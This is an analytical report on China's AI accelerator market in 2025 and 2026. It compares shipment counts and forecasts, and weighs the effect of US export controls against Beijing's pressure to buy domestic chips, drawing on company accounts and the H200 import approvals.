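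Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many cards as Huawei, so Huawei leads on any measure where its average card is more than 2.7 times as good as Nvidia's. The 910C's rated arithmetic speed is 5.4 times the H20's, but rated speed can differ a lot from speed in use. Tom's Hardware reported that the older 910B was only about 10% faster than the H20 in AI work. If every Huawei card had been a 910B with that advantage, Huawei's weighted share would have been 29%, only slightly more than its share of cards.

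A modest number of smuggled chips could also reverse the result for arithmetic speed. The B200 is rated at about 2,250 teraFLOPS, as much as 15 H20s. Nvidia would draw level with Huawei if 154,000 of its 2.2 million cards, or 7%, were B200s. The smuggling the Financial Times described would have supplied about that many in a year at $25,000 each, or about half as many at $50,000. Estimates of which country's chips provide more computing power in China therefore depend heavily on the number of smuggled chips, the hardest part of the market to count.

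In spring 2026 Huawei launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator that it claims has nearly three times the performance of Nvidia's H20, according to Tom's Hardware. If such cards make up a growing share of Huawei's sales, growth in the number of cards sold will understate growth in the computing power they provide.

### Counts and forecasts for 2026

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply a market of about 2 million cards in six months, close to the 2025 pace, so domestic suppliers roughly filled the gap that Nvidia left. Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei 28%, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more cards than they had a year earlier.

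The remaining 19% of the cards came from AMD and the smaller Chinese vendors, whose shares the reports on IDC's data do not give separately. Chinese vendors together therefore had between 47% and 66% of the market, up from 41% in 2025.

Most full-year forecasts give domestic chips a larger share than that, but they measure different things. TrendForce, a research company in Taipei, expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). It expected chip companies such as Huawei and Cambricon to have 56% in 2026, and chips designed in-house by Chinese internet companies to have 23%.

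In August, TrendForce (2026) forecast a higher share for domestic chips, at nearly 90% of the high-end AI chip market in 2026. It cited supplier checks suggesting that H200 shipments into China remained highly uncertain despite reports that Beijing might relax its restrictions. The higher figure may not reflect a change in TrendForce's view since June, because it covers a narrower market. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* gives the same 90% as a share of AI chips in general, which is a much stronger claim.

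The investment bank Bernstein expected an even steeper fall for Nvidia, from 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, according to a chart published by the trade news site MarketScale. Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, was far more cautious in October. It estimated China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, according to Eastmoney. It expected better access to advanced manufacturing and Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory to lift the rate to 68% in 2027, when Chinese companies would ship 4.8 million AI chips. It forecast 95% self-sufficiency by 2030.

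| Forecaster | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Chinese vendors' share of cards shipped | 41% | 47% to 66% in the first half, calculated from its shares |
| TrendForce, June | Chinese chips' share of the AI server market | 66% | 79% |
| TrendForce, August | Chinese chips' share of high-end AI chips | – | Nearly 90% |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | 40% | 8% |
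| Morgan Stanley | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 35% | 45% |

The forecasters disagree almost as much about 2025 as about 2026. TrendForce put the domestic share in 2025 at 66% and Morgan Stanley put it at 35%. Both published their figures after the year had ended, so the gap must come from different data or definitions rather than different expectations about Nvidia's prospects. For example, one firm may have counted money, servers or computing power instead of cards.

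One sign of this is that TrendForce put the share of the internet companies' own chips at 20% in 2025, while in IDC's count T-Head and Kunlunxin together had less than 10% of the cards. Even if every card from the unnamed Chinese vendors also came from an internet company, IDC's total would be only about 13%.

IDC counted 2 million cards shipped in the first half of 2025, including 678,000 from Nvidia. For those 678,000 to match Bernstein's 8% share for the full year, the market would have to reach 8.5 million cards, with 6.5 million shipped in the second half and none of them by Nvidia. Such a jump from the first half is not credible, so Bernstein's figure cannot be a share of the cards that IDC counts. It may refer to revenue or to Nvidia's official sales.

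TrendForce's 21% is barely possible by IDC's way of counting. It would require the year's total to reach 3.2 million cards and foreign suppliers to ship almost nothing after June. The forecast of nearly 90% fits only if "high-end" excludes most of the Nvidia cards that IDC counted.

Forecasts of Chinese companies' chip shipments are just as far apart. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei supplying over half. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million. A much narrower definition could explain the gap. IDC counted 812,000 cards from Huawei alone, so if all of those were high-end, the other Chinese vendors together shipped fewer than 100,000 that qualified.

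For 2026, the DIGITIMES forecast is closer to IDC's count. Huawei shipped 572,000 cards in six months. At that rate it would ship 1.14 million in a full year, slightly more than half of the DIGITIMES forecast. An earlier estimate of about 5 million domestic chips, which Digital Citizen mentions without naming its source, looks much too high. By IDC's count, Chinese vendors shipped at most 1.3 million in the first half, so they would need to ship almost three times as many in the second half to reach 5 million.

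All of these sources report that domestic chips are gaining share. IDC's figures are the most useful for tracking this change because they include card counts for named companies, but they do not show which country's chips do more of the computing.

### Export controls or orders to buy Chinese

Reuters attributed the domestic gains in 2025 to Chinese companies moving to fill the gap left by US export controls, and to "implicit directives" to "buy Chinese" attached to many of the new intelligent computing centres. It cited IDC for the shipment figures but gave no source for these explanations and described no particular directive.

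The card counts are consistent with either explanation. If a company wanted 100,000 Nvidia cards but received 40,000 and bought 60,000 from Huawei instead, IDC would record the same numbers whether Washington had refused a licence, the CAC had told the company to cancel its order or Nvidia had run out of stock. The fall in Nvidia's shipments during 2025 is also hard to attribute to one cause, because US licensing delays and Chinese pressure overlapped for most of the second half. In addition, buyers who rushed to stockpile cards before April would have bought fewer later even without any new restriction.

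Some buyers may have chosen domestic chips for reasons that had little to do with either government. In May 2026 managers at the Chinese chip designer Biren said that cloud companies were keen to test new domestic chips because they lacked the computing power to meet demand for AI services, Eastmoney reported. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, said that software had been Ascend's main obstacle two years earlier and that new programming tools were reducing the advantage of Nvidia's CUDA. Both companies have an interest in making these claims because they sell chips, but a shortage of computing power and better software would each raise domestic sales without any order from Beijing.

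Counts by buyer would be more informative, but the published summaries of IDC's data don't include them. US licence rules apply to both state-funded and private data centres, while the order that Reuters reported in November 2025 applied only to state-funded projects. If Nvidia's shipments had collapsed that winter at state-funded projects but not at private ones, the order would be the most likely cause.

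## Company accounts and tenders: what buyers did in 2025

Company accounts help separate the effects of the two governments' restrictions because companies report sales quarterly. Nvidia's second financial quarter of 2025 ended on 27 July, four days before the CAC summoned the company over the H20. The summons and the instructions to buyers that followed it cannot have caused any fall in H20 sales up to that date.

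### Nvidia's H20 sales

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the US government's licence requirement stopped shipments, according to Nvidia (2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next one. Chinese demand was therefore $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter, though part of that was probably stockpiling. Nvidia also recorded a $4.5 billion accounting loss on H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use, $1 billion less than the maximum it had warned of in April.

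Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to July, according to Paoli's (2025) *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations*. It sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China who was not restricted by US rules, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia stock is clear buying opportunity*. The US government's actions caused the fall in H20 sales in China from $4.6 billion to zero.

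The quarter from August to October is a better test of Beijing's influence. In August the US government licensed Nvidia to ship some H20s to certain Chinese customers, but sales that quarter came to about $50 million, less than 1% of the spring's demand. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that large orders had never arrived, and blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China". By its annual report in February 2026, Nvidia had earned about $60 million in total under the August licences.

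American rules still explain some of this. The licences did not cover every customer, and Washington had not put its demand for 15% of the revenue into a regulation, which Fortune (2025) reported in late August as an unresolved problem for Nvidia. Buyers may also have been using up stock or waiting for a better chip. But Kress described a shortage of orders, whereas in April Nvidia had been unable to ship chips it could otherwise have sold. The reported instructions to Chinese buyers would have caused such a shortage.

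Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) goes further than Kress did, stating that the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, including those designed for China. This is the clearest on-the-record confirmation of this pressure. Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a report, so it carries more weight than an anonymous remark to a journalist. However, Nvidia does not explain how it knows, name an agency or estimate the lost sales. It also blames US export controls for shutting it out of the Chinese market.

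In its annual report, Nvidia also warns that Beijing "could" apply or change the energy-efficiency standards for new data centres in a way that excludes its chips. The company evidently did not think that officials had already done so.

### Nvidia's other sales to Chinese companies

H20 sales were only part of Nvidia's business with Chinese companies. In 2025 Nvidia began sorting revenue by where the customer has its headquarters instead of where it sent the invoice. This raised its China revenue for the year to January 2025 from $17 billion to $25.0 billion, the figure given in the table in Nvidia's *Segment Information*. At least $8 billion therefore came from Chinese companies that paid through offices elsewhere, such as overseas subsidiaries.

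Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell to $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026. H20 sales to China made up only about $4.7 billion of that. The other $15 billion or so came from products including gaming graphics cards, networking equipment, and AI chips that Chinese companies installed abroad, but Nvidia does not give a breakdown.

Most of the money came in the first half of the year. Subtracting the figures for later quarters leaves $13.6 billion for the six months to July and $6.0 billion for the following six months. The end of H20 sales accounts for about $4.6 billion of the drop. The remaining $3 billion shows that Chinese companies also spent less on Nvidia's other products, for reasons not given in the accounts.

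The new method still misses purchases through foreign resellers. When a Taiwanese manufacturer buys Nvidia chips, builds servers and sells them to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia counts the revenue as Taiwanese. In its report for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia estimated that 86% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 14% could have been worth up to $1.9 billion that quarter, and some of it may have been for Chinese companies.

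At $10,000 each, the $4.7 billion in H20 sales represents at most 470,000 cards, about a fifth of the 2.2 million Nvidia cards that IDC counted in 2025. Some of the other cards may have been H20s that Nvidia sold before the end of January.

### AMD's delayed orders

AMD sold about $390 million of the MI308, its chip for China, in the last three months of 2025. It had earlier written off stock because of US export controls. It reversed about $360 million of those charges in the same quarter, which left net charges of about $440 million for the year.

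*AMD CEO Lisa Su says company is not forecasting any China AI* (Gairola, 2026) reported Su's statement that the orders behind these sales dated "from very early in 2025". The customers had therefore chosen AMD before either government's 2025 restrictions. The chips arrived after a delay of more than half a year, once Washington had granted a licence, according to Sun (2026). The sales are therefore not evidence that Chinese companies were ordering American AI chips while customs officers were checking shipments and officials were reportedly banning foreign chips from state-funded projects.

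AMD recorded $390 million of sales to China that quarter, even though one of the Financial Times' sources had said that port checks covered all advanced chips. Officials may have let older orders through or concentrated on Nvidia. AMD expected another $100 million of sales to China in the first quarter of 2026 and was not counting on any after that.

### Chinese chipmakers' revenue

The Chinese chip designers that publish accounts grew very quickly in 2025, from a low base.

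| Company | 2024 revenue, million yuan | 2025 revenue, million yuan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 1,174 | 6,497 | 453% |
| MetaX | 743 | 1,644 | 121% |
| Moore Threads | 438 | 1,505 | 243% |

The figures for MetaX come from TrendForce, which noted that MetaX and Moore Threads were both still looking for breakthrough orders. Moore Threads lost 1.02 billion yuan in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Revenue surged by 243.37%!* (2026), while Cambricon made its first annual profit, of 2.06 billion yuan.

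Together the three companies earned about 9.6 billion yuan ($1.35 billion). Nvidia had sold more than three times as much in H20 chips alone in the quarter to April. Even if all the three companies' growth came from buyers who had wanted Nvidia chips, it replaced only a small part of the $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter that Nvidia lost. Either larger suppliers must have filled more of the gap or buyers must have gone without.

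AI chip sales are hardest to trace at Huawei, the largest supplier. Its 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan covers phones, networks, cars and all its other businesses. TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026) reports the company's statement that its computing business benefited from AI, but gives no separate figure for Ascend. The dividend figures in Hygon's 2025 annual report imply a net profit of about 2.5 billion yuan, but that similarly combines ordinary server processors with AI chips.

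Cambricon's accounts are easier to interpret because chips and systems for data centres brought in more than 99% of its revenue, according to Huanqiu's *Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). In its 2025 annual report, Cambricon says that telecoms operators, banks and other financial companies, and internet companies used its products on a large scale. It attributes the year's growth to rising demand for AI computing and to its own competitiveness. It does not mention official pressure on buyers, but a company that depends on government goodwill would have little reason to do so.

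Cambricon also says in its annual report that it left out information that could harm the company or its partners, as stock exchange rules allow. US sanctions give Chinese chip companies a reason to be discreet about customers and suppliers. The brokerage Huatai Securities wrote in *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026) that steady shipments to internet clients drove growth in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that private companies were important buyers. Cambricon also adapted its software to Alibaba's Qwen models and Tencent's Hunyuan models. That would make its chips more useful to both companies, but it does not prove that either bought any, since anyone can run Qwen.

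Cambricon received little direct state support compared with its sales. It reported 263 million yuan in government grants in 2025, equal to 4% of its revenue. In 2024 it reported 217 million yuan, equal to 18%. The 2025 total excludes any grants that accounting rules treat as part of normal business. Without the reported grants and other one-off items, it would still have made a profit of 1.77 billion yuan. Its growth therefore came from customers' orders, though some of those customers may have been spending public money or following instructions.

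Investors gave Cambricon much more money than the Chinese government did. The company's board committee discussed a new share issue on 25 April 2025, about two weeks after the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence. Cambricon filed a prospectus that spring and raised 3.99 billion yuan in October, mainly to develop chips and software for large AI models.

### Alibaba

In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It reported capital spending of about 39 billion yuan for April to June and just over 31 billion for July to September. These totals include buildings, networks and data centres abroad, so they do not show how much Alibaba spent on AI chips or whose chips it bought.

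Alibaba has disclosed more about selling its own chips than about using other companies' chips. Its chip unit, T-Head, had supplied about 16,500 chips to China Unicom's centre in Qinghai by September 2025, or 6% of the 265,000 T-Head cards that IDC counted that year. Alibaba probably installed many of the others in its own data centres, which would make in-house chips a large part of its switch away from Nvidia.

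The evidence about Alibaba's Nvidia purchases comes from outside the company. Reuters' sources said in September that Alibaba still wanted Nvidia chips, while Fortune (2025) wrote in August that Alibaba and other big technology companies were increasingly using domestic alternatives. Both could be true if Alibaba was short of computing power.

### Tencent

Tencent said more on the record than the other three. Its capital spending fell from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 19.1 billion in the second and 13.0 billion in the third. In May its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had a strong stockpile of chips it had bought earlier. In November the company said that spending for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips rather than a change in its AI strategy.

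Tencent did not say which government had reduced the supply. The first fall came in the quarter when Washington cut off the H20, before Beijing began pressuring private buyers. The second came when both governments were obstructing purchases. The November statement implies that Tencent did not consider domestic chips a full substitute or could not get enough of them, since it could otherwise have bought from Huawei or Cambricon.

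In September 2025, however, Tencent said that it had fully adapted its AI infrastructure to mainstream domestic chips and was using them across its services, according to Particle News' *China Deepens AI Chip Shift*. "Adapted" means that Tencent's software can run on the chips, which doesn't show how many it had bought. Tencent made the announcement in the same week as the reported order to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, when a public commitment to domestic chips would have pleased regulators. But adapting software at that scale takes many months, so Tencent must have begun well before the order.

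### ByteDance

ByteDance is a private company and does not publish full accounts, so nearly everything known about its chip purchases comes from unnamed sources. In January 2025 people familiar with its plans told the Financial Times that it had budgeted 40 billion yuan for AI chips in China that year. About 60% of the orders were to go to domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and the rest to Nvidia. ByteDance disputed the report.

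If the figures were right, ByteDance was already planning to buy mostly domestic chips months before the instructions of August and September. The plan would also fit The Information's later report that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. Forty per cent of the budget was 16 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion, enough for roughly 200,000 H20s. That would be over 40% of the H20s that Nvidia sold to China between late January 2025 and January 2026.

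ByteDance's stockpile would have reduced its need for domestic chips, while the reported ban on Nvidia chips in its new data centres would have increased it. ByteDance's split between suppliers in 2025 is not public.

### Baidu

Baidu has relied on its own chip designs the longest. In April 2025 it announced that it had started up a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin, which it said could train large models. Baidu must have planned a cluster of this size well before Washington restricted the H20 that month, and it finished it more than three months before officials questioned the company about its Nvidia purchases.

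Baidu's choice is poor evidence that the 2025 instructions worked. The American export controls of 2022 and 2023 may have influenced it more, because they gave Chinese companies with chip subsidiaries a reason to develop them. Baidu has not published the share of Nvidia chips in its data centres, and the officials who met the company in August presumably thought it was still buying some.

### China Unicom's centre in Qinghai

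On 16 September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a China Unicom data centre in Xining, in the western province of Qinghai. It held nearly 23,000 domestic AI chips with a combined capacity of 3,579 petaFLOPS. T-Head had supplied about 72% of the chips, and the rest came from companies including MetaX, Biren and Zhonghao Xinying, according to The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips*. China Unicom planned to buy more from Tecorigin, Moore Threads and Enflame. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push* attributes the centre to China Telecom, apparently by mistake.

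The average capacity works out at about 156 teraFLOPS per chip, close to the H20's 148. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal* (2025) reported that a table in the broadcast also compared domestic cards with Nvidia's. The table included Huawei's Ascend 910B, which suggests that Huawei was among the smaller suppliers to the centre.

None of the reports mentions foreign AI chips. However, CCTV was promoting domestic technology and had no reason to show Nvidia servers if there were any, and RCR Wireless (2025) described the centre as only "partly" powered by domestic processors. The chips CCTV counted were all domestic, but the foreign share of the whole centre's chips is not known for certain.

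The centre is also far from finished. China Unicom plans 20,000 petaFLOPS, which would take almost 130,000 chips at the current average performance per chip. The reported cost of $390 million would then be about $3,000 per chip, including the building. That is less than a third of the price of an H20, so the reported cost probably excludes many of the chips still to be added.

China Unicom planned to increase its investment in AI computing by 28% in 2025, according to the Swiss business school IMD, which put the company's total AI capacity at more than 17 exaFLOPS. On that basis, the Qinghai centre provided up to a fifth of it. The chips in China Unicom's other 300 or so clusters have had much less publicity, and older ones would be more likely to contain Nvidia chips.

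### Tenders by China Mobile and China Telecom

China Mobile's tender for AI equipment for 2025 and 2026 shows how a buyer can exclude foreign chips without banning them. One package in the tender was for Huawei's "CANN ecosystem" and so required Ascend chips. Bidders for that package competed on the server and its price, but not on the chip. All three winners that MLex names, Henan Kunlun Technology, Sichuan Huakun Zhenyu and Wuhan Yangtze Computing Technology, are Huawei partners that build Ascend servers.

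A requirement like this makes commercial sense, because a company that already runs Ascend chips saves work by buying more of them. It also suits a buyer under political pressure to buy domestic chips, and the tender documents would look the same in either case.

China Telecom worked with Huawei at Shaoguan, in Guangdong province. In April 2026 it opened a data centre in the same city with Alibaba, built around 10,000 T-Head Zhenwu chips. The partners expect to expand it to 100,000 chips, and Alibaba's cloud unit called the cluster "fully domestic", according to Quartz (2026). State telecoms companies were therefore an important early market for T-Head, which would otherwise have depended heavily on its parent company, Alibaba.

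### How purchases compare with the timing of instructions

Cambricon's quarterly revenue can be set beside Nvidia's H20 sales, although Nvidia's quarters end about a month later.

| Quarter | Nvidia's H20 sales to China | Cambricon's revenue, billion yuan | New restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | Not published | About 0.99 | – |
| January–March 2025 | $4.6 billion | 1.11 | – |
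| April–June 2025 | None | 1.77 | US licence requirement for the H20 |
| July–September 2025 | About $50 million | 1.73 | Chinese pressure on private buyers |
| October–December 2025 | About $10 million | 1.89 | Wider port checks, reported order to state-funded projects |
| January–March 2026 | Not published | 2.9 | – |

The figure for late 2024 is derived from Huatai's growth rate of 91%. By that figure, Cambricon earned more than four-fifths of its 2024 revenue in the last three months of the year, so its sales rose sharply before either government acted against the H20. Its largest quarterly rise in 2025 was 59%, in the quarter when Washington stopped H20 sales. Its revenue fell slightly in the quarter when Beijing began pressing private buyers.

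That does not show that the pressure failed. If Cambricon's customers waited even half as long for their chips as AMD's did, orders from August and September would have become revenue in early 2026. Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026) reports that revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 160% higher than a year earlier. Cambricon had also prepared for higher sales by increasing its inventory from 1.77 billion to 4.94 billion yuan during 2025. But the rise in revenue could instead be a delayed response to the American licence requirement, or the result of growing demand for AI. GMT8 Press' *Can we achieve a hundred billion in revenue this year* (2026) reports that investors asked about changes in the customer mix and the rise in inventory at a briefing in April 2026. Chairman Chen Tianshi was optimistic about demand but gave no revenue forecast.

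State buyers' purchases fit the reported timetable even less well. China Unicom had installed 23,000 domestic chips in Qinghai seven weeks before Reuters reported the order to state-funded projects, and must have bought them earlier. Local targets, the company's state ownership and the shortage of Nvidia chips explain the purchase better than the order does. The November order may have required the remaining state buyers to do what many were already doing.

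Private buyers' Nvidia purchases closely tracked American rules in the first half of 2025, when sales stopped within days of the licence requirement. Chinese pressure mattered most from August, when it helped keep sales from recovering. Its effect on purchases of domestic chips is much less clear. Alibaba and Baidu were already using their own designs, Tencent cut its spending, and ByteDance had reportedly been planning since January to buy mostly domestic chips.

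The split between state data centres using domestic chips and private ones using Nvidia chips is probably less sharp than it looks. State television publicises state companies' purchases of domestic chips, while private companies have reasons to keep quiet about both Nvidia chips, which might annoy Beijing, and Huawei chips, which might annoy Washington.

Spending continued to move towards domestic suppliers in 2026, according to a July report, *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026). Cambricon's revenue and profit more than doubled in the first half of the year, according to *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double* (Zheng, 2026). In August, Nvidia still excluded Chinese data-centre chip sales from its forecasts. In November, Washington restricted remote access to American chips. Leading Chinese model developers indicated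 that they would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster in response, according to a brokerage report cited in Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

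## Cases in which only one government blocked sales

The US and Chinese governments both obstructed Nvidia's sales in China for much of 2025, but their effects are easier to separate when one allowed a product and the other stopped it. If Washington licenses a chip and Chinese companies order it, but Chinese customs officers turn it away, Beijing has blocked the sale. Companies that change their plans after Washington closes a source of computing power that Beijing tolerated are probably responding to Washington.

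Comparing these cases gives better evidence of which government stopped a sale than of why a company then bought from Huawei. There are only a few cases, and they are not independent, because each government reacts to the other. Permission usually comes with conditions, which may themselves deter buyers. A company that does not buy from Nvidia can also wait, rent chips abroad or buy fewer chips instead of replacing the whole order with domestic ones.

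| Case | Washington | Beijing | Result | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, late April to July 2025 | Blocked sales | No reported order to private buyers yet | Nvidia's sales in China fell from $4.6 billion a quarter to zero | Buyers had stockpiled |
| H20, August to October 2025 | Licensed some customers | Discouraged purchases | About $50 million of sales | Both governments were in the way |
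| H200, January to November 2026 | Allowed sales, with conditions | Refused imports, then admitted small batches | Several companies got about 10,000 chips each, after orders for over 2 million | American conditions caused some of the delay |
| RTX Pro 5500, autumn 2026 | Allowed sales | Position unclear | Orders for over 3 million cards | Deliveries unknown |
| Renting Nvidia chips abroad, from November 2026 | Required licences | No known objection | Three companies began moving part of their 2027 budgets to domestic chips | Beijing was still keeping out most H200s |

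### The H200 orders and Beijing's refusal

Within weeks of President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in total. These figures come from sources who spoke to Reuters, whose article The Standard ran as *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Nvidia had 700,000 of the chips in stock. Reuters also cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from China. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so real demand may have been smaller than either order figure.

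Beijing intervened before any Nvidia H200 chips arrived. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a report on 8 January 2026 that officials had told companies to pause orders. The following week, as the US rule on H200 sales took effect, the customs administration told customs agents that it would not let the chip into China, according to three people briefed on the matter. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. In a Reuters report in The Standard, one source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons. Suppliers of H200 parts, which had been working around the clock to ship as early as March, paused production, the Financial Times reported.

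Two weeks later Beijing partly relented. While Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, officials approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and other companies were queuing for approval, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Officials had also discussed requiring the companies to buy a quota of domestic chips in return. They were still finalising the conditions of the approvals, which one source said were so restrictive that customers were not placing orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*.

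No Chinese agency has confirmed the refusal, but American officials and Nvidia later supported reports of it on the record. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government had not yet let companies buy the chips. In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the H200 had brought in no revenue in China and that the company did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. The evidence for the January approvals is weaker because it comes only from anonymous sources. The lack of deliveries afterwards is consistent with the claim that the conditions on those approvals were too strict for them to be useful.

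Reuters' sources said in Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) that by mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, from Nvidia or distributors such as Lenovo, but that no chips had been delivered. One source said companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Trump took Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a summit with President Xi Jinping in Beijing that week, but the sales stayed stalled for another two months.

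### The approval procedure

On 8 July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps under 200,000 in total (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relayed the story). The South China Morning Post then found a source of its own for the plan, as Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, wrote. Together with the Financial Times' later account of the first deliveries, these reports describe a procedure with four steps:

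1. Washington licenses Nvidia to sell a company up to a fixed number of chips.
2. The company tells Chinese officials how many it needs, and why a domestic chip would not do.
3. Officials decide case by case how many may enter mainland China.
4. Customs officers admit that batch, and the company has to keep the rest of its American allowance outside the mainland.

In January officials had told companies to buy only when necessary. Under the procedure, a company had to show in writing or in person that its purchase was necessary. It is unclear which agency makes the final decision or whether officials ever imposed the domestic-chip quota they had discussed.

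In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By 18 August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That limit is higher than the 75,000 reported in May. Washington may have raised it, or the sources may have been describing different licences.

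### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

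If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the 600,000 chips had arrived in less than four months. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. Reuters did not report who owned them, and Nvidia did not comment. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia again left data-centre chip sales in China out of its forecast on 17 November, so it was evidently not counting on Beijing to allow new orders that winter.

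The two governments' rules help explain why the chips ended up in Hong Kong. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it. The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), kept a presumption that BIS would refuse exports to Chinese companies' units in other countries. Chinese regulators wanted most of the chips kept outside the mainland and told companies they could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Hong Kong was therefore one of the few places that suited both governments. But it does not have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, so most of them could not be used there.

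The chips in a Hong Kong warehouse are the best evidence that Beijing alone was holding back sales. They had already left the United States, so unless someone smuggled them, they had passed the American licensing and testing requirements. They only had to cross the Chinese border to reach the companies that wanted them.

### Why Beijing admitted so few

Officials loosened the restriction because Chinese AI developers were short of computing power for training. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and domestic chips that rival the H20 lag far behind the H200. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the approvals were a "middle-ground solution" that would temporarily ease the training bottleneck and give domestic chipmakers more time. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, doubted that domestic chips could soon fill the gap.

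*In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, reached a similar view after the January approvals. It quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as accepting that imports of advanced chips could relieve pressure on AI research, although his association represents companies that compete with Nvidia. MERICS also noted that smaller companies, which needed less computing power, were being drawn towards domestic suppliers while the largest ones got permission to import.

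The limits protected the rest of the market for domestic chipmakers. According to The Information, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, where weaker chips are good enough and much of the future demand lies. By Reuters' measure, 600,000 H200s would match the computing power of 3.6 million H20s. IDC counted only 2.2 million Nvidia cards of all kinds shipped in China in 2025. Letting in the whole stockpile at once could have left domestic chipmakers with far fewer orders just as they were expanding. An allowance of 10,000 chips is enough for a company to train a large model, but it would still need domestic chips.

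Security may have played a part too. Reuters' sources said the H200's detour through the United States, where Washington collects its 25%, had made Beijing uneasy about tampering and hidden vulnerabilities. The State Council had also issued two regulations on supply-chain security in spring 2026, which prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. But it would have been odd for officials to give the chips to the country's leading AI developers if they had seriously believed the chips had been tampered with.

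Reuters wrote in January that Beijing might be holding back the H200 as a bargaining tactic. Later events make this less likely to have been the main motive. Chinese officials did not release the chips at the May summit, the obvious occasion for doing so, and they relaxed the restriction two months later for companies that could show a need.

### How Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import enough Nvidia chips could still use them in another country. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, would buy and install the servers. The Chinese company would rent computing time on them, send its training data over the internet, run the job remotely and download the finished model. The chips never entered China, so they needed neither an American licence for export to China nor clearance from Chinese customs.

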